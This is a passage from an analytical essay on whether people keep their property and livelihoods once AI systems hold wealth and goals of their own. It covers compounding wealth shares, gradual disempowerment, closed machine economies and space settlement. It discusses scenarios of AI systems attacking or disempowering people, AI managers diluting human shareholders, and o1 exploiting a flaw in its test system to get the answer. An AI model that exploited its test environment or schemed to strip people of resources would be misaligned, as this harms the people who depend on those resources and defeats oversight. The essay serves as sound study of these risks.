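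Guive's argument relies on trade among the AI systems, so it doesn't require people's labour to be valuable. The two proposals could support each other for a while, with useful work protecting people at first and the AI systems' need for secure property protecting people later. But both would fail against a system that didn't need people and wasn't afraid of other AI systems.

Some of Salib and Goldstein's other suggestions would help make an attack less attractive. They would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves without oversight, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since these rights could make the systems stronger or hide their strength. They also mention a device that would destroy resources the AI systems want if they seized power. In the example of the town, a threat to ruin half the land would lower its value to the settlers from 100 million dollars to 50 million,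 so trading would again pay better than attacking, even if the war cost only 30 million. But the settlers would then have a reason to find and disable the device before they attacked.

Rights would give AI systems something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them. At present, a system that expects its owner to delete it has little to fear from a fine. But a fine deters only a system that the state can force to pay, so this protection also weakens as the systems get stronger.

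### What the law and today's AI systems show so far

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue in their own name, as companies already can in almost every legal system. The draft Delaware bill would extend these rights to a company run entirely by an AI system. That would still fall well short of letting an AI system keep its earnings and spend them on goals that no owner chose. Salib and Goldstein don't expect judges to grant AI systems such rights against written law, or AI companies to open bank accounts for their obsolete models unless the law requires it.

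AI agents already cross boundaries that people have set, and some have hacked crypto wallets. In an older case that Yudkowsky describes, OpenAI's o1 model was meant to break into a program during a security test, found that the program hadn't started, and used a flaw in the test system to start it with a command that revealed the answer. He sees this as a sign that training AI systems to solve hard problems also makes them persistent. But o1 was looking for the answer its testers had told it to find, and it didn't get past the system's main security barrier. Nobody had offered it a trade as an alternative to breaking in, so the case is weak evidence of how a system with its own goals would treat people who had something to sell.

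## Living on property instead of wages

A person whose work is worth only 3 dollars a day can still live well if she owns enough and AI systems respect property. Someone with 100,000 dollars of assets that return 20% a year can spend 20,000 dollars a year without reducing the original sum. At a return of 5%, she would need 400,000 dollars for the same income.

### A retired species

Retired people live on savings, pensions and state benefits instead of working. Hanson has long used them as a model for humanity's future, including in *Prefer law to values*, where a retiree chooses a country to live in.

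Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the idea for an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes em wages falling until they barely cover the cost of running an em. The ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. He hopes ordinary humans can retire, because ems may be reluctant to rob people who share their legal, financial and political systems and have social ties to them. A review on Econlib (2016) calls this argument "much weaker than it looks".

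Hanson writes in his blog post *Retiring Humans* that he presented the comparison to about 70 retired people, and many of them thought only empathy stops workers from killing pensioners and taking their things. He thinks there are economic reasons too, and he has a point. If workers voted to seize pensioners' shares, younger savers would worry that their own savings could be taken next.

But workers also expect to grow old, and most have parents. Ems are similar, since Hanson expects them to retire to a slower speed after a career of perhaps a century as they experience it. A law that let ems rob retired humans would put their own retirement at risk. AI systems that want to settle space may never retire, and they won't become human. Humanity would also need its savings to last for as long as there are people, whereas pensioners need theirs for only a few decades. Hanson says the em era might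 be over in a year or two, and that he doesn't know what would follow.

### Growing richer while owning less of the total

People can get richer while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose people own 99% of all assets and AI systems own 1%. Every asset returns 20% a year. People spend 3% of their wealth each year, and the AI systems reinvest everything.

Human wealth then grows by 17% a year and AI wealth by 20%. Starting from 99 and 1, the two holdings after *t* years are 99e^(0.17*t*) and e^(0.20*t*). They are equal when e^(0.03*t*) = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / 0.03, or about 153 years. (If returns arrive once a year instead of continuously, it takes about 181.)

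| Year | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 4,900 times | 96% |
| 100 | 24 million times | 83% |
| 153 | 200 billion times | 50% |
| 200 | 580 trillion times | 20% |

No economy on Earth could grow like this for so long, so the lower rows only illustrate the logic. People get richer every year and would hardly notice the AI systems' share for the first half-century, after which it rises quickly.

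The rate of return doesn't affect when the AI systems' holdings catch up with people's. At 10% or 40%, the holdings would still be equal after 153 years, because the two growth rates differ only by the 3% of wealth that people spend each year. If people instead spent a fixed share of their income, a higher return would bring the date forward. Someone who spends 15% of her income spends 3% of her wealth when assets return 20%, but 6% when they return 40%, in which case the AI systems would catch up in 77 years.

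AI systems would also catch up sooner if they invested better than people, taking about 57 years if they earned 25% while people still earned 20%. Earnings from work could matter more. Suppose people pay AI systems 1% of their wealth each year to manage it, and the AI systems save the whole fee. The holdings are then equal after 39 years, or 40 if the AI systems start with nothing, so the yearly fee matters far more than how much each side owns at the start.

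However, AI systems might not be able to save that fee. A commenter on the forum post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* expects AI systems to earn no more than subsistence unless laws or strong social norms raise their pay. That matches Korinek's machines, which were free but poor because there were so many of them. To save anything, AI systems would need an advantage that competitors couldn't copy, such as private knowledge of which companies will succeed.

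People could slow the change by spending less. If they spent 1% of their wealth a year, it would take 460 years. They could also keep their land. If land rent stays at 5% of all income and people never sell any land, their share of income can't fall below 5%, however much else the AI systems own. The AI systems would also fall behind if they spent money on goals that earn no return, such as launching probes that settle space and never send anything back. But patient AI systems would probably build up their wealth first and launch most of the probes later.

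### Bicycles and hectares

A small share of a huge economy can buy many manufactured goods. If the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 99% to 1%, their income still rises about tenfold. Investors can build more bicycle factories, so if a bicycle costs the same to make as before, people can buy about ten times as many.

The supply of land is fixed. If every buyer, human or artificial, spends a tenth of its income on land, rents rise a thousandfold and people can afford 1% of the land instead of 99%. A family that used to rent ten hectares can now rent about a tenth of a hectare. The number of bicycles people can buy therefore depends on how much wealth they have, while the amount of land they can afford depends on their share of total wealth. Energy behaves like land to the extent that its supply is fixed, and producing food requires both.

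The same thing happens in the 153-year example. Once AI systems own nearly everything, the economy and its land rents grow by almost 20% a year, while human wealth grows by 17%, so the amount of land people can afford halves about every 23 years.

Korinek sees early signs of such competition in the rising prices of things AI needs most, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think a general rise in such prices is probably a long way off. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise, and the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they also expect these owners to receive all income eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. People would be wise to own some land and energy as well as shares before then.

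### The debate about capital after AGI

Much of the recent debate is about which people would be rich. L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would become more powerful because it could buy talent directly. This is difficult today because investors often can't recognise talent, and the most talented people may care about something other than pay. The rocket company Blue Origin, for example, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. With AI, anyone who could afford the chips could run a copy of the best researcher. Investment funds might start hundreds of companies without looking for human founders. Poor people with good ideas would lose their main way of overtaking rich people.

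Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from the work of Thomas Piketty, the economist who argued that wealth naturally concentrates. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. But robots can use the extra hammers, and once they do, Trammell and Patel argue, nothing stops large fortunes from growing faster than small ones. Nearly everything would then end up with those who started rich, save the most and take the right amount of risk.

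Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a milder version, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stops changing.

The patient investor in this reasoning need not be a person. An AI system that saves everything for a distant goal fits Trammell and Patel's description of the eventual winner better than any family does. A commenter on their essay similarly objects that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital and the human share will fall to roughly zero.

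The commenter relies on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures at best. The new wealth was in factories, canals and railways. Many industrialists began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so a landowner couldn't have bought a stake in every new business. Beren points out that even today no fund holds a stake in every startup.

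Landlords could take nearly everything a tenant farmer could spare because they knew what each field would yield. They didn't know what factories would yield, so the industrialists kept much of the gain. Beren thinks AI systems would gain from people's ignorance in the same way. If 1% of the owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the share halves after 69 rounds. Beren suspects that newcomers get more than half of the owners' share each round, which would leave the old owners with less than 1% after seven rounds.

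One reader of the forum copy of Beren's essay said that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied by citing the French royal family, the Qing dynasty, and the many nobles whose descendants no longer live on rents. The heirs' wealth doesn't refute Beren, who expects people to become much richer while their share shrinks. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* similarly says that many aristocrats did well individually while their class lost influence, and it treats a peaceful change of this kind as acceptable.

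Another reader had a stronger reply. If people had completely loyal AI systems, they would know as much as any rival and would probably keep most of the capital. In the example above, loyal managers would hand back the 1% fee, and the AI systems that work for themselves would need 153 years to catch up instead of 39. This argument depends on people being able to tell which systems are loyal.

### People who own nothing

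Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of the population owns 1% of the public company shares held by American households. About half of this group's wealth is real estate, mostly their homes. A cheap house in Kansas City shelters its owner, but it doesn't earn her anything from a boom in robots. She may also be unable to buy shares in the fastest-growing companies. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

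Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for about 75 years because they had plenty of workers who could become much more productive with imported machines. That advantage disappears if machines don't need workers. Even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, they would probably get no more than about 5% of the world's income for a long time.

People without property could try to save while they can still earn a living. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance that they will within a century. Once wages had fallen that far, anyone who lost their savings couldn't replace them by working.

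People without enough property to live on would need support from taxes or charity. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 20% growth a year, that would take about 55 years. The recipients would be comfortable but economically irrelevant, unless they received assets they could keep.

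Trammell and Patel therefore recommend taxing capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, and using the money to spread ownership. They admit that one country would find this hard to do alone. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade, but at a 100% return this would take only a year. Countries would have to agree on a tax, and even then some capital might move to the open sea or into space, where no country could easily collect the tax.

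### Losing property within the law

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors raise the main objection to living on property in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people to take part, and that people could lose control step by step as machines replace them, without any AI system having to seize anything. Owners whom nobody needed could lose their claims through taxes, dilution or new rules.

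Property tax shows how this could happen without any ill will. A woman owns her house outright, on a plot worth 100,000 dollars, and pays a 1% tax of 1,000 dollars a year. Data centres then need land for solar panels, and the plot's value rises to 10 million dollars. Her tax is now 100,000 dollars a year. She can sell and be rich for a time, but any other plot she might buy now also costs a hundred times as much.

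AI managers could use company law to dilute human shareholders. An investor who owns 100 of the 1,000 shares in a company worth 1 million dollars has a holding worth 100,000 dollars. The company's AI managers could issue 9,000 new shares to businesses they control, at 10 dollars each instead of the fair price of 1,000. The company would then be worth 1.09 million dollars, each of its 10,000 shares would be worth 109 dollars, and the investor's holding would shrink to 10,900 dollars. Courts can forbid such deals today, but the shareholder has to notice them, and Beren expects AI managers to know far more about their companies than human investors do. The forum post *Keeping capital is the challenge* likewise argues that capital keeps its value only as long as investors can get reliable information.

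Legislatures have also rewritten property law before. Fee tails, which made landed estates pass intact from heir to heir, helped families stay rich for generations. Most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago.

Whether people could stop such changes depends on why governments listen to them. L Rudolf L thinks governments listen largely because industrial states needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. He also notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Trammell and Patel answer that people could keep power even if the economy didn't need them, because the ability to destroy things also gives power. Technology may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. They hope societies can find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say.

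One of the paper's authors rejects this in a comment under their essay, because biological weapons kill people but do little harm to a government that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the government would have a reason to keep fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no damage. The author also lists other reasons states have needed people: officials and soldiers are human, crowds can revolt, and voters can remove a government. The author expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as human labour loses its value.

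This seems right about the direction, but the timing is much less certain. A parliament could keep protecting human owners for decades after their work stopped mattering, and Beren expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power. Hanson's shared law would also help, since AI systems that held shares in the same companies would lose money from the same dilution, but it wouldn't help against a rule that applied only to people.

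### Korinek's three remedies

Korinek proposes three policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for scarce resources: a subsistence income, property rights reserved for people, and steering technological progress.

A subsistence income is the simplest option, but it must keep up with the price of what people need. If the payment rises by 3% a year and rents by 17%, the amount of land it can rent halves in about five years. Taxing natural resources alone wouldn't raise enough at first. World output is a little over 110 trillion dollars a year, so a tax that took the entire 5% share going to natural resources would pay each person about 2 dollars a day. Korinek notes that technology may reduce the income people need, as it would if farms could grow the same food on less land. The payment would still be an allowance that a government can repeal.

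Reserving resources for people directly protects them from rising prices. If the law sets aside enough farmland and electricity and forbids anyone to sell them to AI systems, nobody can outbid the people who depend on them. But the law also prevents those people from selling or leasing the resources for more money. Five people on a hectare might have to turn down 1 million dollars a year from a solar company. As such offers grow, AI systems have more reason to campaign for repeal, and so do any people who would rather have the money. A reserve just large enough for food and housing would probably last longer than a claim to most of the Earth.

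Steering technology could mean developing machines that help workers instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel think this cannot keep labour necessary for ever, because higher wages make it more profitable to replace workers with machines. Beren would instead prevent the development of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. Beren sees little commercial reason to build such systems, but a reader of the essay objected that an agent able to pursue long-term goals is worth more to a business, just as a capable employee is.

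Of the three policies, only Beren's kind of steering addresses the cause of the shrinking share, and governments would have to start it while they could still enforce it. Banning AI ownership at the start would not be enough, because a 1% management fee would let AI systems that began with nothing catch up in 40 years. The law would also have to stop them from keeping what they earned.

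## An economy that no longer produces for people

AI systems that keep their earnings may spend them all on things that other machines make. In a *closed machine economy*, machines produce only for other machines. Such an economy could have mines, banks and rising output, but no human would work in it or buy anything from it. This is hard to picture because people usually think of production as ending with a human customer.

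### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines how an economy could gradually stop producing for people, starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes technology improves people's lives, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops supplying families and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

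If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. Alexander thinks such an economy could keep growing for centuries and would be completely pointless.

A company makes more profit when it replaces a worker with a cheaper robot, but it gains nothing by getting rid of a customer, because she brings in money. It loses her only if she can no longer pay or if somebody else offers more for the batteries. The story therefore needs a reason why the owner of the trucks can outbid the mother.

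### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's simplest closed loop consists of a steel company that needs mining robots and a mining-robot company that needs steel. Each will accept the other's product as payment, and neither cares whether anyone else wants steel or robots.

Suppose it takes 10 tonnes of steel to build a robot, and each robot digs enough ore in its lifetime to make 12 tonnes. (These figures are illustrative, as Alexander gives none.) Then 100 robots supply the steel for 120 new ones, and the number grows by a fifth each generation until ore or energy runs short. If each robot dug only enough ore for 9 tonnes, 100 robots would be followed by 90 and then 81, and the loop would die out. A closed economy therefore has to make more than it uses up, but it doesn't need a customer at the end. A real one would also need power stations, chips, repair shops and much else, and Alexander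 says he can't judge whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

Economists argued about this long before AI. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) quotes the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who held that the size of the market doesn't depend on how much people consume. He argued that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for consumer goods falls but demand for other goods makes up for it. In a passage that the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg quotes, he says supply need never exceed demand, however little people consume, if planners can move labour and capital freely between industries.

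Luxemburg called this running in circles. The coal industry grows so that the iron industry can grow, which lets the machine industry grow, which lets factories make more consumer goods for the growing number of coal, iron and machine workers. She asked which new consumers all this expanding production was for.

The robots show that Tugan-Baranovsky's arithmetic can work. Luxemburg's question about motive is a good one if the owners are human, since they may see no point in building more mines forever. AI systems that want to settle space would have a reason to keep building them, because they would want the steel for probes.

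### Why the economy might keep serving people

Alexander gives two reasons to doubt his story. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. A very rich person could pay to set up the loop of steel and robots, but Alexander can't see why anyone would want to.

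Ownership should lead back to people too. One fund may own a company and another fund may own that fund, but people put in the original money. Alexander calls humans the "stockholders of last resort", though he adds "is this right?" in brackets.

It may not be. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines an automated version of Uber that takes payment in Bitcoin and gives part of each fare to anyone who supplies its computing power. Some of the profit might go to the programmer, but the service could run without paying her, and then it would have no shareholders. But its drivers and passengers would still be people, and it would fail if they stopped using it.

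A closed loop could also form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that responded to each other and pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. The only result was an absurd price. An accidental loop that ran mines and factories would be more like the factories in Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which keep delivering goods without end.

Alexander also worries that production could drift away from human needs. There might be a hundred companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, each with slightly different goals from the company it supplies. If 99% of what each company does serves its customer's purpose and the errors compound, only 37% of the mine's work still serves people. If the share is 95%, less than 1% does. As an example, he cites traders who considered spending millions on platforms floating halfway between New York and London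 to profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve.

But customers limit drift, because they can stop paying. A trucking company that gets the wrong batteries will look for another supplier. Drift is more likely to last where buyers can't tell what they are getting or owners can't tell what their companies are doing.

The forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how owners could lose track of what their companies are doing, an idea it credits to Alexander. In its scenario, companies let software manage them because they would otherwise fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from outside the group. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch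 to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Meanwhile, people get plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people.

The story doesn't fully explain why the companies stop serving their shareholders. Competition may force a company to automate and reinvest nearly everything, but it could do both and still pay its shareholders later. One possible reason is that getting the board's approval takes time. If a rival's software closes deals in seconds, a board that insists on approving each deal loses business, so it lets its own software close deals without approval. Every board might do this while wishing that none of them had to. How far the companies would then drift from what shareholders want depends on how reliably the software acts in shareholders' interest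 when nobody is checking.

### When AI systems have goals from the start

Finally, Alexander considers people deliberately creating an organisation with preferences of its own, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research. If it held 0.1% of all money, roughly 0.1% of the economy would serve mathematics and the rest would serve people. He isn't very worried, because such an organisation would influence production only in proportion to its share of the money.

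AI systems that want to settle space are like that charity, except that they could spend any amount of money on their goal. They would deliberately finance the loop of steel and robots that no human had a reason to finance, so it wouldn't take an accident or a hundred layers of drift. They could also outbid the mother for batteries if they had more to spend. They would be harmless only if their share of the money stayed small, but patient investors can increase their share, as the example of people who spend 3% of their wealth a year showed.

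Suppose the battery company sells to whoever pays, and people do 90% of the spending, so they get 90% of the batteries. If AI systems come to do 90% of the spending, they will get that share instead, even though the company has the same goal and perhaps even the same human manager. Every company began by serving people or by supplying a company that did, but that doesn't affect what it sells now. Korinek's machine-only economy works in the same way.

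Alexander doesn't expect the future his essay describes. He thinks a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around its predecessors.

### Would the economy collapse without human customers?

A common reply is that people will remain the source of all demand, even if machines do almost all the work. An AI tool doesn't mind being switched off, so it has no reason to buy anything. Companies would therefore still need human customers, and once most jobs were gone, governments would have to give people an income to spend. Otherwise companies would have no sales and couldn't pay for their AI.

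This is plausible for tools, but it leaves out AI systems with their own goals. Even tools can create demand that has little to do with consumers. If two rival companies or armies each tell their software to outgrow the other, both will order chips and power stations for as long as the race lasts.

Producers also don't need customers whose spending they have to fund themselves. Suppose a baker gives a passer-by 5 dollars, and he spends it on a loaf. She has her 5 dollars back and one loaf fewer, so she would have done better to eat the loaf herself. Automated companies that paid taxes to fund their own customers would be in the same position. Their owners could use the machines to build palaces or rockets instead. A sudden loss of customers can still cause a recession, because a bread factory can't quickly switch to making rockets, but the economy could eventually do without people's spending.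 There are other good reasons to give people an income, such as keeping them fed and preventing a revolt.

Investors had a version of this argument in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report from the future, imagines office workers losing their jobs to AI and cutting their spending, which pushes companies to save money by buying more AI. It notes that machines spend nothing on nonessential goods. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2% and American shares fall by 38%. Citrini calls output that benefits the owners of compute but never reaches ordinary consumers "Ghost GDP".

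The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that this could happen only if income from work collapsed and the owners of capital never spent their profits. The firm expects owners to reinvest, distribute, spend or pay tax on their profits, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

That is a good answer to the fear of a crash. But if AI systems own the companies, they can reinvest all the profits and still leave the piano teacher without pupils.

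### When money doesn't come back

People could also become cut off from the machine economy because they can't afford to keep buying from it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models where money goes after someone spends it. The model has two agents, A and B, each of which can be a person, an AI system or a group.

A spends a fraction *p* of its money on B's products and the rest on its own. B spends a fraction *q* on A's products. Money that an agent spends on its own products stays with it, as it would in a town whose people buy from one another. Each dollar gives A *a* units of benefit if A spends it at home and *b* units if A spends it with B. In the long run, A holds a share *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, so its benefit per period is

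V(A) = q(pb + (1 − p)a)/(p + q).

B's benefit has the same form, except that B gets *d* units per dollar at home and *c* units per dollar when it buys from A. If *b* is greater than *a*, buying more from B gives A more for each dollar but leaves A with fewer dollars to spend.

Suppose people (A) and AI systems (B) have 50 dollars each, and each side gets one unit of benefit per dollar spent on its own products (*a* = *d* = 1). The table compares what happens when each side gets 1.5 units per dollar spent on the other's products (*b* = *c* = 1.5) and when it gets 3.

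| Benefit per period | 1.5 units per dollar | 3 units per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys from the other | 50 each | 50 each |
| Each spends half its money on the other | 62.5 each | 100 each |
| Each spends everything on the other | 75 each | 150 each |
| One buys only at home, the other spends everything on it | 100 for the one that buys at home | 100 for the one that buys at home |

At 1.5 units, full exchange would raise each side's benefit from 50 to 75. But if people stop buying while the AI systems continue, all 100 dollars end up with people, who then get 100 units by spending them at home. The AI systems can reason in the same way. Each side does better by buying less from the other, whatever fraction the other spends, so the only stable outcome is that neither buys anything from the other and each gets 50.

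If each side gets 3 units per dollar from the other, a side that stops buying falls from 150 to 100, so exchange can last. Each side must get at least twice as much for a dollar from the other as it gets at home, because keeping the money at home doubles how much of it a side holds. Even then, not trading remains a stable outcome, since if only one side started buying, it would never get its money back.

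By the same reasoning, a buyer can do better by avoiding the cheapest supplier. In an example with three agents, one supplier offers 9.8 units per dollar but spends only 1% of its money with the buyer. The other offers 1 unit per dollar but spends half its money with her. She does slightly better with the second supplier because she ends up holding about 27% of all the money instead of 3%.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Either AI agent gives any buyer more per dollar than either human does. The AI agents never buy from the humans, because they get more from their own products. The humans then can't afford to buy from the AI agents, because none of the money would come back to them. In every stable outcome, the two groups are separate and the AI agents do nothing for the humans.

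### Why the model disagrees with Ricardo

Ricardo's England and Portugal wouldn't trade under these rules, even though both countries gain from trading. England gives up cloth that takes 100 men to make and gets wine that would take it 120 men to make, which is 1.2 times as much for its labour. Portugal gets about 1.13 times as much. Both figures are far below 2.

The models differ because Ricardo's countries pay each other in goods, and the rate of exchange can settle anywhere between their opportunity costs. In the model by Cai and colleagues, each seller offers one kind of product at a fixed value for money. Making the product uses up nothing, so there are no opportunity costs and nobody can have a comparative advantage.

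Letting prices move would undo much of the result. Suppose an AI system gets 1 unit per dollar from its own products and 0.8 from a person's. She sells nothing to it and runs out of money, so she cuts her price to a quarter. A dollar now buys 3.2 units from her, and the AI system has a reason to hire her. (She may still earn too little to live on.)

Spending patterns are fixed too, because each agent chooses its fractions once and keeps them forever. Agents care only about the average over an endless future. Real traders could agree to keep buying only while the other side does, which would make 75 units each possible in the first example. A hungry woman might reasonably spend her last dollar on bread made by machines, even though it won't come back to her. Cai and colleagues plan to add different kinds of products and to give present benefits more weight than future ones.

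Their prediction that the two groups won't trade therefore seems much too strong. But people can't keep buying forever from AI systems that have no use for anything people make, and price cuts wouldn't help. People would have to pay from their savings, and then by selling land or whatever else they own.

### Could people simply trade with one another?

If the machine economy neither hires people nor buys from them, they can still work for each other, as a barber and a baker can. If they still had today's fields, power stations and tools, they could live about as well as they do now, even if they looked poor beside the machines. If they ran out of dollars, a town could print its own notes, and it would hardly matter that AI systems refused to accept them.

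People would have difficulty keeping their farmland. Imagine a town of 1,000 people with ten farms, each of which feeds 100 of them and earns its owner 30,000 dollars a year. The space settlers offer one farmer 10 million dollars for his land. Earning that much from farming would take him over 300 years, so he sells. He can buy food from the machine economy for the rest of his life, but the other 999 people must now live on what nine farms grow. Bread becomes more expensive, and the barber, who had no land to sell, eats less. After a few more sales, the townspeople can't feed themselves, although nobody has robbed them and every seller is better off.

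The town also needs tractors, fertiliser and medicines, and it can't make them all itself. If most of humanity traded together, there would be enough customers for a tractor factory and perhaps even a chip factory, but a few thousand people would have to buy such things from the machine economy or go without. They could farm as people did before tractors, but that takes more land and labour to produce the same food, and they may already be short of land.

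AI systems can outbid people for energy in the same way. People can also lose what they need without selling it. For example, a farmer may still own land but have no water to grow wheat. In the story of the self-contained companies, machines gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, none of which they need.

People can trade with each other even if AI systems buy nothing, but only if law or physical distance stops those systems from taking, buying up or spoiling the land, energy and tools that people depend on.

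### Partial separation

Human and machine economies could be partly separate. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss this for markets in which AI agents deal with one another, which they call a sandbox economy. Its *permeability* is how much it and the outside economy affect each other. This can range from agents taking part in the ordinary economy to nothing crossing the boundary between the two.

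"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that an agent economy closely connected to the human one will emerge without anyone planning it, and warns that crises could spread from one to the other. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. To slow down such a crisis, agents could use their own currency, which people would exchange for ordinary money under supervision. Some payments could also require proof that the recipient is a person, such as an iris scan or confirmation by people the system has already verified.

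Tomašev and colleagues think a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. That is true if the agents work for people, because people would get nothing out of it. But a sealed economy of space settlers could still be very useful to the settlers.

If people live by trading among themselves, what matters most is which goods and resources can be traded between their economy and the mach 

ine economy. The worst arrangement would be one in which AI systems buy no human work but can buy farmland and electricity. It would be much better if people could import machine-made tractors and medicines while the law stopped AI systems from buying the land and energy people live on. People would still need some way to pay for these imports, such as renting out desert where nothing grows. A separate currency wouldn't be enough to protect the farms, because a farmer who wants a machine-made tractor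 will accept the machines' money for his field.

No one person or company can decide how permeable the boundary is, either. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as the collective result of many people's choices, so changing it requires people to act together. If ten farms share a river and nine owners refuse to sell, the settlers can still buy the tenth farm, furthest upstream, and use the water there.

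## Space settlement and whether Earth would be left alone

Competition over farms and rivers would matter less if AI systems left Earth. Systems that aim to settle space intend to leave anyway, so perhaps people could keep the planet without having to sell or defend anything.

### Room for everyone

Nearly all the matter and energy the settlers could use lies beyond Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. The Milky Way contains roughly 250 billion stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes flying at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion other galaxies, and that launching probes to every galaxy within range would take no more than six hours of the Sun's energy output.

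Earth is also a poor place for heavy industry. Launching a kilogram of rock fast enough to escape Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules, compared with about 63 on Earth, where the atmosphere also adds drag. Solar panels on the ground are in darkness half the time. People would fight for Earth, but asteroids have no inhabitants to resist. If the settlers took the resources that were easiest to exploit first, they might not take farmland for a very long time. That would meet one of Korinek's exceptions, in which AI systems have no use for the scarce things that keep people alive. People could then live by trading among themselves.

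This is a good reason to expect the settlers to go elsewhere first, but a weaker one to expect them to leave Earth alone altogether. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent system needn't choose between the Sun and the living things on Earth, because it can harvest both. It would only need to get more energy from Earth than it used in harvesting it.

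### The $77 comparison

Yudkowsky imagines the settlers building a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch most of its light. Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it covers roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. If the settlers left a gap for Earth's sunlight, they would give up that share of the energy they could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77.

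Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich; he would have to want to. Even if he spent his fortune $77 at a time on things picked at random, he would run out after about 2 billion payments, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

The comparison holds for an agent that gains nothing by sparing Earth, since sparing it would still mean giving up a little energy. It assumes that the settlers can always use more. If they wanted only to send one probe to each galaxy, six hours of sunlight would be enough and they could leave the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems will be so easily satisfied. He says that if a company built a system that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

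*On Eating the Sun*, a post on an online forum, expects AI systems to turn at least half of the Sun into machines, probably within 10,000 years. It argues that computing helps with almost any goal, that the physical limit on how much a computer can do depends on its mass and energy, and that the Sun has most of the mass within four light-years. Leaving a gap in the swarm of machines to let sunlight reach Earth would then not help people, because much less of the Sun would be left to shine through it. The AI systems could light Earth artificially instead. If they could convert mass to energy perfectly, 5 billion years of light would take less than a trillionth of the energy in the Sun's mass, but they would also have to keep Earth in a suitable orbit.

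### What a swarm would do to Earth

Armstrong and Sandberg describe one way to build the swarm. First, a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that mine the planet and throw material into space. It takes five years to turn that material into working collectors, which then beam power back to speed up the mining. Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Sunlight on Earth would hardly change for most of that time and then drop steeply.

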